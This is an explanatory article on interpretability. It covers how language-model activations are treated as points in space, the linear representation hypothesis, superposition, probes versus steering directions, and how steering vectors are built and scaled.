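# Geometric pictures of neural network representations and how they are used to control behaviour

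## Activations as points in space

A neural network works in stages, and its intermediate results at each stage are a list of numbers, called activations. A list of two numbers can be treated as a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of three as a point in a room. A list of four thousand is a point in a space nobody can draw, but the same formulas for length, angle and distance apply there. Researchers look at where these points fall to find out what a network has learned. If the points for requests a chatbot refuses are in one place and the points for requests it answers are in another, the difference between the two places is plausibly how the network represents refusal. Moving a point from one place to the other might then change whether the chatbot refuses.

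This work belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internals. The experiments require reading and overwriting those internals, so most use open-weight language models, whose developers publish the learned parameters, or small networks that the experimenters train themselves. Experiments on the largest commercial systems are much less common.

### One vector per token per layer

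Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. Its layers then revise these vectors in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron), which works on each position by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector h at a position. Each computes something new and adds it on:

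h′ = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any layer, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. They put its width at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Its value at one layer and one position is an activation, and the space of all values it could take at that layer is activation space. Northeastern University's *Week 2*, a set of course notes on steering, uses the prompt "The cat sat on the". If that prompt is five tokens and the model has twelve layers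 and 768 dimensions, the model computes 13 activations at each position, counting the starting vector. The whole prompt then gives 65 points, or just under 50,000 numbers.

There is usually no good reason to expect a single number in the list, such as the 200th, to have a meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotate the whole space, and rotate the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. (They treat the normalisation step in each layer as something that can be folded into the neighbouring weights.) The rotation changes the individual coordinates but preserves lengths and angles, so it is safer to base a description on lengths and angles.

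Some recent models complicate the scheme. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large open models, describes a residual stream widened into several parallel vectors per position, which learned matrices mix from layer to layer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has four, though a typical attention or MLP block effectively uses about two, according to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026). Each block still receives one ordinary vector, a weighted blend of the streams, which can be treated as a point in space. But a change to the blend reaches later layers only through that block's output, whereas a change to an ordinary residual stream is also carried forward directly. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly.

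### Changing a vector partway through a run

Running a model is ordinary arithmetic, so with a few lines of code a researcher can pause it between two layers, change a vector, and let the remaining layers use the changed version. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual tool, a hook, which is a small function that the software calls whenever a chosen layer finishes. In the paper's experiment, the hook added a fixed vector at every token position, at three layers, for every new token the model generated. The later layers processed the result like any other activation, and the model's weights did not change.

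Besides adding a vector, researchers can use activation patching, which replaces an activation with one recorded under different conditions, for instance from the same model on a different prompt. With either method, as *Represented but misread* (2026) notes, they can repeat the computation at will with and without the change. Most sciences rarely allow this. The input, the weights and every other activation up to that point are identical in both runs, so any difference in the output comes from the change, apart from differences caused by random sampling of tokens.

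Interpreting the difference takes more care. A vector added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, and attention can copy its effects to later positions, so one small edit can affect much of the subsequent computation. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a vector's effect depends on the activation it is added to and on what the remaining layers do with the sum. The altered activation may also be one the model would never produce on ordinary text. If the output turns to nonsense, the reason may be that the later layers never learned to handle such an activation.

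### Length, angle and projection

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Let h = (3, 1) be the activation and v = (0.6, 0.8) be a direction that may represent politeness. A direction here is a vector of length 1, and v has length 1 because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.

The norm of a vector is its length, by Pythagoras: ‖h‖ = √(3² + 1²) = √10, or about 3.16. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

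h · v = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

Because v has length 1, this number is also the projection of h on v, meaning how far h extends along that direction. Walking 2.6 units from the origin along v leads to (1.56, 2.08), the point on the line closest to h. What is left over is the perpendicular remainder:

h − 2.6v = (3, 1) − (1.56, 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08)

The remainder has length 1.8, and its dot product with v is zero, so it has no component along v. The two parts add up to h, and their squared lengths add up to the squared length of h, since 2.6² + 1.8² = 10. If v does represent politeness, then 2.6 measures how strongly the activation represents politeness, and the remainder contains everything else. Adding a multiple of v to h changes the 2.6 but not the remainder.

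The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their norms. For h and v it is 2.6 / 3.16, or about 0.82, which gives an angle of roughly 35 degrees. Cosine ignores length, so the activation (6, 2) has the same cosine with v as h does but twice the projection, 5.2. Papers differ in whether they report the cosine or the projection, and the choice matters whenever activations vary in length.

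The norm also sets the scale for any intervention. Adding v to h is a large change, about a third of h's length, but adding it to an activation of norm 100 would be a change of only one per cent. The relative size matters because most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each block. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) accounts for this by setting the size of the added vector to a chosen multiple of the average norm at the positions being changed, so the same multiple gives an equal relative change at every layer.

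Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular, whereas on a flat drawing they often point much the same way. In d dimensions, the cosine between them typically has a magnitude of around 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.2 (an angle of 78 degrees) looks negligible on paper but would be very unlikely to arise by chance in a space that large. Real activations do not spread out evenly in all directions, so the random figure is only a rough baseline, but it explains why researchers take an interest in cosines that look tiny.

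### Reading activations: probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects one concept in activations. The researcher collects activations from polite and rude sentences, for example, and fits a direction and a threshold that best separate them. With v as the direction and 2 as the threshold, h scores 2.6, so the probe labels it polite. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about the concept, but the model's later layers may not use it.

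Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need anyone to name the concept beforehand. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. In the example from Northeastern University, it expands the activation's 768 numbers to 16,384, then rebuilds the original 768 from those. Training rewards an accurate rebuild and penalises using many of the 16,384 at once, so almost all of them are zero for any given activation. Each nonzero number is the amount of its direction to add to the sum. Researchers then look at which texts activate a direction and label it, for example, as "medical terms".

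A sparse autoencoder returns directions whatever shape the data have. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a curve in activation space along which words are arranged by how they rhyme. A sparse autoencoder covered the curve with separate directions carrying labels like 'words beginning with "Hor"', and nobody reading the labels would have guessed that the curve was organised by rhyme.

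### From word arithmetic to language models

The idea that concepts have a geometry is older than today's language models. In the early 2010s, researchers trained small networks to give every word one fixed vector, based on the words that appear near it in text. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reported that taking the vector for King, subtracting Man and adding Woman gives a point whose nearest word is Queen. This suggested that Woman minus Man is a step that can be reused from any starting point.

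The famous result that King − Man + Woman gives Queen is weaker than it sounds. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, explain that the standard test excludes the three input words as answers. Without that rule, the nearest word is usually the starting word, here King. Much of the apparent success comes from King and Queen already being close together. Pairs like France and Paris raise a subtler problem. If country names sit together in one part of the space and capitals in another, then every arrow from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the arrow from France to Beijing. So Fournier and colleagues compared correctly matched pairs with shuffled ones. The correct arrows were more parallel in several standard sets of word vectors, which suggests that the clusters explain only part of the regularity.

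Image generators, which turn a point in a "latent space" into a picture, came next. In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016) used one trained on faces to make a "smile vector". He averaged the points for smiling faces and subtracted the average for faces that weren't smiling. This method, called the difference of means, is still probably the most common way to get a direction. Adding the vector put a smile on a face, and subtracting it took one off. But the difference of means picks up every difference between the two groups. Women smiled more often than men in the training photographs, so removing a smile also made the face more masculine. White fixed this by repeating images until the groups were balanced.

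In 2023 researchers applied the same arithmetic to the language model GPT-2-XL. They recorded the model's activations on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", took the difference, multiplied it by five and added it early in the model's processing of the prompt "I hate you because". The model called the person wonderful, whereas without the added vector it had called them a coward. The published examples were the best of several attempts, and some vectors failed, including one meant to make the model speak French. Others had added vectors to a language model the year before, but had found them by optimisation, which was slower. Researchers now call a vector used this way a steering vector.

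### Three pictures and what people use them for

In the direction picture, a concept is a direction, and the concept's strength is the distance along it. The claim that networks generally work this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. In the region picture, a concept is a bounded part of the space, as with the country names, and what matters is whether the activation lies inside it. In the manifold picture, the activations for a concept lie near a smooth curve or surface. An example is the loop that some researchers draw through the average activations for the seven weekdays, which *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines.

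One use of these pictures is to describe what a network has learned. Goodfire trained a small model to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car rolls about in a valley. The model's activations for different positions of the car lay along a curve, with neighbouring positions next to each other. This description alone does not predict what would happen if someone changed the activations.

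Predicting the result of an intervention is a harder test. If the string is how the model represents position, then sliding an activation along it should move the car smoothly, and cutting straight across the bend should not. When Goodfire slid activations along the string, the car moved up and down the hill. Cutting straight across garbled the predicted image or made the car jump to another spot where the path crossed the string again. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models, where steering in a straight line tended to push next-token predictions away from the intended distribution.

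White had found the same problem in image generators, and a simple calculation shows why. Take two random points in a space of 100 dimensions, with each coordinate drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each point lies about 10 units from the origin, and the two are nearly perpendicular, so the point halfway between them has a squared length of about (100 + 100) / 4 = 50, and a length of about 7. Almost none of the points used to train the generator are that close to the origin, and the images from the middle of the path came out weak. White's solution was to follow an arc instead of a straight line. He was also looking into a latent space constructed so that straight lines would be safe. This is the remaining use of geometric pictures, designing the training so that the network learns a chosen geometry.

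A geometric picture can work well for changing a model's output but poorly for classifying its inputs. White also used his smile vector to detect smiles, scoring each face by its dot product with the vector. With one of his two image models, this classified 87 per cent of faces correctly. With the other, it classified 68 per cent correctly, compared with 52 per cent for labelling every photograph "not smiling". Adding the vector in that second model still made faces smile.

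## Concepts as directions

White's smile vector relied on one direction standing for smiling in every face. Researchers who study language models assume the same about refusal, gender or sentiment, and the general form of this assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 447 new papers using that phrase in 2025, against two in 2022. Many of these papers use the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it. Testing it is difficult because the name covers several claims that can be true or false independently.

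### What the hypothesis claims

The version that made the phrase popular comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Suppose a model has a direction w₁ for politeness and another, w₂, for French. In a linear representation, the activation for a polite French sentence is

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

Here x₁ measures how polite the text is, x₂ measures how French it is, and further terms cover everything else the model represents. Only this last step has to be linear. The earlier layers can compute x₁ in an arbitrarily complicated way.

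The formula implies that politeness adds the same vector to a French sentence as to an English one, and that making a sentence more polite moves its representation only along w₁. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) call these properties "Composition as Addition" and "Intensity as Scaling". They also allow for a fixed offset, so zero intensity need not be at the origin.

Whether the formula fits a model depends heavily on what you count as a concept. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the hypothesis as a plain sum of concept vectors, which is the same in any order. If the only concepts were dog, man and biting, then "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would get the same activation. Separate directions for dog-as-biter and dog-as-bitten would distinguish the two sentences, but adding them changes the list of concepts.

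Lee and colleagues describe a similar result from the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to read the board from the activations of a small GPT-style model that had learned only from records of games. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent at the fourth layer. A piece's colour follows from whether it belongs to the player about to move and which colour that player has, but a linear probe can't combine those two facts. Anyone who had tried only the black and white probes would have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

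The original formula also gives each concept a single direction. Anthropic later called this confusing, because a concept could span a plane and still add and scale as the formula requires. For example, the weekdays might lie around a circle, with each day having its own direction in the plane. Anthropic thought interpretability research could adapt to such concepts with little change, but would have to start over if addition or scaling failed.

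### The strong and weak forms

The weak form of the hypothesis is that a model stores some of its concepts as directions, and the strong form is that it stores all or nearly all of them this way.

There is plenty of evidence for the weak form. Lee and colleagues list studies that found directions for the sentiment of film reviews in GPT-2 and Pythia models, and for the latitude and longitude of places in LLaMA-2. Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the few large commercial models on the list, and strengthening that direction made the model bring up the bridge in its answers. This partial linearity is often enough for steering, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026).

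Lee and colleagues object that the weak form is almost impossible to refute. If someone finds a concept with no direction, a defender can reply that the hypothesis only covers some concepts. They propose replacing the general question with one about a specific model, layer, concept and set of inputs. A linear representation then exists if some linear function of the activation predicts the concept on those inputs with an error below a stated limit. This hypothesis is much less exciting, but an experiment can refute it.

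The strong form has had fewer open defenders. Elhage and colleagues came fairly close to defending it in 2022, when they conjectured that linearity is widespread and that non-linear representations would generally be inefficient for networks. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known evidence against it and argues that some concepts, such as the days of the week, need more than one dimension. That rules out "one concept, one direction" as a universal law, but it is compatible with addition and scaling.

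A finding by Csordás and colleagues, also in the survey, is stronger evidence against the idea that a vector's length measures a concept's intensity. They studied GRUs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, and found that these networks stored a token's position in the sequence as concentric layers. Length encodes position in these networks, so it can't also measure intensity. However, a result on GRUs is limited evidence about transformers.

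Hernandez and colleagues tested whether relations between things are linear by looking for a matrix and an offset that would turn a model's activation for a subject into its activation for the related object. This worked well for countries and their capitals but not for companies and their chief executives, although the model had learned both kinds of fact well. So a model can learn a fact without having this particular linear structure for it. The strong form looks false if it is read as a claim about single directions, though the weak form looks safe.

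### Superposition

A model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions can have at most 4,096 perpendicular directions, but it probably represents far more concepts than that. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder with 13 million directions on one of its Claude models. Some of these directions represented San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the team found none for the small coffee shops that Claude could also answer questions about. They therefore guessed that the true number of directions was at least a hundred times larger. The guess depends on each coffee shop having its own direction, which is close to assuming the strong form.

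Superposition is the proposed explanation of how so many concepts fit. The model gives them directions that are only nearly perpendicular, and high-dimensional spaces have an enormous number of those. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard argument to count how many fit. Build each vector by tossing a coin for every coordinate, and writing +1/√d for heads and −1/√d for tails. The chance that two such vectors have a cosine larger than μ in magnitude is then at most

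2 × exp(−dμ²/2)

With d = 4,096 and μ = 0.1, this is about 2.5 in a billion. Because bad pairs are so rare, there must be a set of about 28,000 vectors with no bad pair. Doubling the width to 8,192 squares the size of the set, to nearly 800 million. Keeping the original width but allowing cosines of up to 0.2 gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ vectors.

The price is interference. If you read politeness by taking the dot product of h with w₁, you get

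h · w₁ = x₁ + x₂(w₂ · w₁) + x₃(w₃ · w₁) + …

Every other active concept adds a small error to the politeness reading. Suppose 100 others are active at unit strength in 4,096 dimensions. Each shifts the reading up or down by about 0.016, the typical size of the cosine between two random directions. These shifts partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of their number, to about √100 × 0.016, or 0.16. The reading would be 1 when politeness is present at strength 1 and 0 when it is absent, give or take 0.16 in both cases.

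With a threshold of 0.5, an absent concept would count as present only about once in 1,500 readings. But a model with a million concepts would still have nearly 700 false alarms on every activation. If 1,000 concepts were active instead of 100, the noise would grow to about 0.5 and the threshold would be of little use. Superposition therefore needs sparsity, where only a small fraction of concepts are active at any one time.

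The cancellation also depends on luck. If all 100 cosines had the same sign, the interference would be 1.6, larger than the concept itself. Garg and colleagues proved that, if the readings are linear, about k² × log m dimensions are enough to keep the error small for every combination of k active concepts out of m, and that it is impossible to do much better. The required width roughly quadruples when the number of concepts active at once doubles, but only doubles when the total number of concepts is squared. Non-linear decoding needs only about k × log(m/k) dimensions, so a model could store concepts as a sum of directions and still pack them too tightly for linear probes to read.

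These calculations show that there is room, but not that training uses it. Elhage and colleagues tested whether it does on networks small enough to inspect completely. In one experiment, a network had to compress 20 made-up features into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them, with some features counting more than others in the training score. A linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The team then added a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, to the output. When many features were active at once, this network also kept only five. When features were sparse, it stored extra ones in superposition, starting with the less important ones.

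One arrangement the model learned places two features in a single dimension, pointing in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first is active, with strength 0.7, then h = 0.7. The ReLU recovers 0.7 for the first feature and, from −h = −0.7, zero for the second. The scheme fails only when both features are active, which happens on average once in 10,000 inputs if each is independently active 1 per cent of the time. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

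### Reading a concept and writing it

So far, the same direction w₁ has served to add politeness to an activation and to measure it. The best directions for adding and measuring a concept can be quite different, partly because concepts can overlap. Suppose a model represents "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 1 has the activation (2.6, 0.8). The dot product of this activation with cat's direction is 2.6, which is too high because happy contributes 0.6. The dot product with (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to happy's direction, is 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, the correct strength for cat.

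Garg and colleagues call the vector that writes a concept its representation vector and the vector that reads it its probe vector. For accurate reading, a concept's probe vector must be nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' representation vectors, but the representation vectors can be far from perpendicular to one another. In an extreme construction, a concept's representation and probe vectors are almost perpendicular to each other. This requires long vectors. If every vector has length 1 and the readings are nearly exact, a concept's two vectors must be almost the same.

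Correlated noise can separate the two jobs even when there is only one concept to find. Take polite and rude sentences whose average activations differ by (1, 0). Within each group the activations vary, with covariance

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

Each coordinate has variance 1, and the two tend to rise and fall together. Perhaps both go up in long sentences. The second coordinate has the same average in both groups, so it seems useless for detecting politeness. But it measures much of the noise in the first coordinate, and a probe can subtract that noise out. The best linear probe for normally distributed groups multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance:

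Σ⁻¹(1, 0) = (2.78, −2.22)

This vector is 39 degrees away from the difference of means. With equal numbers of polite and rude sentences, a classifier that uses the difference of means gets 69 per cent right, and one that uses the probe gets 80 per cent.

The difference of means is the natural choice for writing, since adding (1, 0) moves the average rude activation onto the average polite one. The probe's vector, scaled to raise the probe's score by the same amount, is about (0.61, −0.49). Adding it lowers the second coordinate by about half a unit, although polite and rude sentences don't differ there. The probe's score would rise as intended, but the model might respond to the change in sentence length or whatever else the second coordinate encodes. This mismatch may also partly explain why White's smile vector, a difference of means, put smiles on faces in a model where it was poor at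 detecting them.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, built a method for image networks around the distinction between writing and reading directions, which they call encoding and decoding directions. In the earlier methods they review, a classifier's weights approximate the decoding direction and a difference of group means estimates the encoding direction. They criticise many researchers for using decoding directions in tasks that require encoding directions, such as measuring how much a concept influences a prediction.

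Their own method does not need labelled examples. It finds decoding directions by grouping activations that point in similar directions, then estimates an encoding direction for each. It also uses the network's weights to favour concepts whose borderline cases coincide with inputs on which the network is uncertain. On synthetic data, where the true pairs were known, the method recovered them. On four families of real image networks, its decoding directions often scored substantially better on interpretability measures than those of other unsupervised methods, and the team used the pairs to correct some of the networks' mistakes. The true pairs are not known for real networks, so the evidence that the method finds the right ones is less direct.

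Sparse autoencoders also learn two vectors for each concept, an encoder vector that detects it and a decoder vector that adds it to the reconstruction. Researchers have disagreed about which vector is the concept's true direction. According to Garg and colleagues, neither is more genuine than the other.

### Choosing an inner product

Rotating activation space preserves angles, but at the very end of a language model even angles depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The model scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product λ · γ of its final vector λ with that token's vector γ. If we double the first coordinate of every λ and halve the first coordinate of every γ, every score stays the same, and so does every prediction. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a whole family of such changes that leave the output the same. But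 this change turns the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) for λ into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. So we can't tell from the model's behaviour whether the two concepts were really perpendicular.

The same stretch affects reading and writing vectors in opposite ways. It doubles the first coordinate of a vector to be added to λ, as it does for λ itself, but a probe's first coordinate must be halved to give the same readings. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that the two are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of d numbers. A cosine between a probe and a steering vector has no meaning until somebody chooses an inner product, which is a rule, such as the ordinary dot product, that turns two vectors into a number and so defines length and angle.

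Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, wanted a rule based on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if either can change without the other. Gender and language are an example, since "king" can become "queen" or "roi" or, with both changes, "reine". Their causal inner product makes separable concepts perpendicular. In practice they estimate it from the covariance C of the token vectors across the whole vocabulary:

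⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v

Stretching the space changes C as well, in just the way needed to keep the answer the same.

This rule also connects reading a concept from λ with writing it. Let u be the difference γ(queen) − γ(king). The dot product λ · u reads gender from λ, because it is the logarithm of how much more likely "queen" is than "king" as the next token. A value of 0.7 means about twice as likely. Writing gender means adding C⁻¹u to λ. If v is the corresponding difference for English and French, this addition changes the language reading by vᵀC⁻¹u. That change is zero because the two concepts are perpendicular under the new rule, so in the ideal case steering one concept does not affect the other.

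In LLaMA-2 7B, Park and colleagues found directions for gender, translation and the relation of country to capital, but not for the relation of part to whole. They also found that separable concepts were close to perpendicular, as the theory predicts. This does little to confirm the definition, which may still be useful. In high dimensions almost any two directions are close to perpendicular, and Lee and colleagues cite work showing that multiplying by an inverse covariance can produce the same pattern in random vectors. The critique *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't.

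All three authors have since moved away from a single fixed rule. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) measure the distance between two final vectors by how much the model's predictions differ, so the geometry varies from place to place. They describe the common practice of adding a probe's weights directly to an activation as a "type mismatch".

### Why training might produce linear structure

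The simplest explanation for why networks would represent concepts as directions is that the next layer can read them easily. Most of a network's computation consists of matrix multiplications, which are large batches of dot products. If one layer represents politeness as a direction, a neuron in the next layer can detect it with one dot product. Elhage and colleagues argue on these grounds that linear representations are the natural format for a neural network. A non-linear code can also work, but the network needs extra layers to decode it. The argument is plausible, but there is no proof that training always finds the efficient solution.

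A more mathematical explanation starts from the training objective. A language model learns to match the probabilities of next tokens in its training text. It computes the log-odds between two tokens as the dot product of λ, the vector representing the text so far, with the difference between the two tokens' vectors. If changing "he" to "she" always shifts the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by the same amount, whatever the rest of the text, and likewise for "actress" over "actor", then a model that matches those odds must shift λ's dot product with each of these differences by a fixed amount. Within the subspace the differences span, the shift in λ must therefore be the same vector in every text. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang et al., 2024) proves a result of this kind under assumptions about how the training data arise. In the paper's experiments,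 linear structure also appeared when the assumptions didn't hold, so matching the odds can't be the whole explanation.

If linearity comes from the predictions, models that make the same predictions should have the same linear properties. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds in either all or none of the models that give the same output probabilities.

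The mathematics describes the last layer, but the best evidence for linear structure comes from the middle layers. Lee and colleagues describe a study of hallucination, refusal, sycophancy and other behaviours in which probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. The non-linear structures in their survey appeared most often in the last layer. Nobody has a good explanation for this difference between layers. Linearity is also correlated with the training data. Merullo and colleagues found that linear maps between subjects and objects tend to appear when the two often occur together in the training text, and to be missing when they rarely do, but it is not known whether frequency causes the linearity.

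### What a successful probe shows

Much of the evidence for directions comes from linear probes, which can score well even when they haven't found a direction for the concept. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can perfectly separate 4,000 examples with random labels, unless the points are arranged in some special way. A high score on the training examples is therefore not evidence of a direction, so researchers test probes on new examples. Hewitt and Liang suggested also training the same kind of probe on a made-up task, such as predicting labels assigned to words at random, and measuring how much better the probe does on the real task. Neither check helps if the concept is correlated with something else in the data, as smiling was with being a woman in White's photographs.

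A probe that passes these tests shows that a linear function can extract the concept from activations on that kind of input, but this does not establish the full hypothesis. A straight line can separate any one of seven points around a circle from the other six, so seven linear probes could identify the weekdays perfectly even if the model stored them as a loop. Similarly, a probe that separates polite from rude sentences does not show that very polite sentences lie further along the direction than mildly polite ones. To show that, the probe must predict degrees of politeness.

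A probe's failure is as easy to misread as its success, because the network may still contain the information the probe missed. The Othello probes for black and white did badly even though the network represented the board. Lee and colleagues also cite a study in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than linear probes did, in several languages.

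The largest gap is between the information a probe can detect in a model's activations and the information the model uses. Lee and colleagues separate claims about how a representation forms from claims about whether later computation depends on it. A model's activations might carry information about politeness simply because the input contained polite words, even if no later layer uses that information. To test whether later layers use it, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes accordingly. Adding the probe's weights to the activation is a poor test, because the vector that best detects politeness may be the wrong one for making the output more polite. The model may therefore still use the concept even if this kind of steering fails.

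## Steering by adding a vector or rotating towards it

Steering can show whether a model uses a direction. It is also useful in practice, because if adding a vector makes replies more polite, a developer can change the model's manner without retraining it or rewriting its prompt. The arithmetic is trivial, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the vector and how much of it to add.

### From contrasting examples to a vector

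Suppose you want a chatbot's replies to be more polite. You collect polite and rude replies, preferably to the same requests, so that little else differs between the two groups. You run them all through the model and record the activations at one layer. The steering vector is the difference of means:

s = (average polite activation) − (average rude activation)

Then, as the model writes a new reply, you add a multiple of s to the activation at that layer, at every position:

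h′ = h + αs

The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α should make the replies ruder. Many researchers first rescale s to length 1, so that α alone sets the size of the added vector.

Papers differ in how many texts they use and which tokens they take activations from. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, used 256 pairs of texts per concept and recorded one activation at the last token of each prompt. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, used 144 texts per concept, half of which contained the concept, and averaged the activations over all tokens. The activation at the last token can reflect the whole prompt, but an average over many tokens is less affected by one unusual word.

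Researchers usually find the layer to steer by trial. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tried every second layer of three models. The best layer was 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 20 in Gemma-2-9B, all at or somewhat before the halfway point. Most other layers had no clear effect, plausibly because early layers have not yet computed the concept and the next token is largely settled by the late layers. This pattern is not a firm rule, since Aparin and Gaintseva steered three-quarters of the way through all seven of their models and still changed the outputs.

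Researchers also choose the strength by trial and error. Wu and colleagues tried a range of strengths on half of their test instructions, picked the best, and scored it on the other half. Without that split, a method could look good only because its strength happened to suit the test.

### Means, probes, autoencoders and gradient descent

A difference of means can serve as a steering vector without any training. The weights of a trained linear probe can also serve as one, although the vector that best detects politeness may be poor at producing it. With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher searches the feature labels for something like "polite phrasing" and adds the matching decoder vector.

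Gradient descent works backwards from the output. The researcher starts with an arbitrary vector s, adds it while the model processes polite replies, and repeatedly adjusts it to make those replies more probable:

choose s to maximise the sum of log P(next token of the polite reply | text so far, with s added)

The model's weights stay fixed throughout. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduced a variant called RePS, which compares pairs of replies. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) explains that one half of the RePS objective rewards a vector for making a reply with the concept more probable than a neutral reply. The other half, used for suppression, rewards making the neutral reply more probable.

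It is debatable which of these vectors is the most "natural", meaning the closest to what the model itself uses. The difference of means is a good candidate because it isn't optimised to produce a particular output, so it can't exploit a quirk of the later layers. Adding the whole difference also moves the average rude activation to the average polite one, which is probably near activations the model produces anyway. However, as White found with his smile vector, the difference of means also includes everything else that differs between the groups.

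The researcher's choice of examples can't bias a sparse autoencoder's directions in the same way. But the directions depend on the autoencoder's size and training, and a label based on the texts that activate a direction may not describe the effect of adding it. Vectors found by gradient descent often give the best results, but there is the least reason to think that the model uses them on its own. Such a vector may raise the probability of polite words through a computation that the model never performs when it processes polite text.

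*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a "shift adapter", a lightweight add-on trained to steer Gemma-2-2B towards each of 500 concepts. A faster training rate improved the steering score slightly, from 0.851 to 0.867 out of 2, but made the adapter worse at detecting the concept, lowering its detection score from 0.607 to 0.571, where 0.5 is chance. The drop in detection matters a lot if you want to know how a model represents politeness, but it may not matter at all if you only want polite replies.

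### Why strength adds up in log-odds

For a choice between two outputs, the log-odds of a behaviour tend to change in proportion to the strength of the vector. The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's probability. Doubling the strength doesn't double p itself, since a behaviour that started at 60 per cent would then soon pass 100.

The reason is easiest to see in the last layer, where the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" is the dot product of the final vector λ with γ(Yes) − γ(No). Adding αs to λ therefore adds α times the dot product of s with that difference to the log-odds. This change is the same for any input text, provided the final vector is not rescaled afterwards.

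Further layers follow a vector added halfway through the model, and they aren't linear, so there the result needs an assumption. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the model represents a concept linearly, in the sense that a linear function of the activation gives the log-odds that the model assigns to it:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w · h + b

Replacing h with h + αs gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = w · h + b + α(w · s)

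Again, the steering adds α times a constant. Suppose the constant is 1 and the behaviour starts at 5 per cent, a log-odds of −2.94:

| Strength | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.94 | 5% |
| 1 | −1.94 | 12.5% |
| 2 | −0.94 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 4 | 1.06 | 74% |

The probability of a behaviour follows an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle. A vector that raises one behaviour from 50 to 73 per cent would raise a rare one from 0.1 to less than 0.3 per cent. Someone who tested only the rare behaviour might conclude that the vector did nothing, although its effect on the log-odds was the same.

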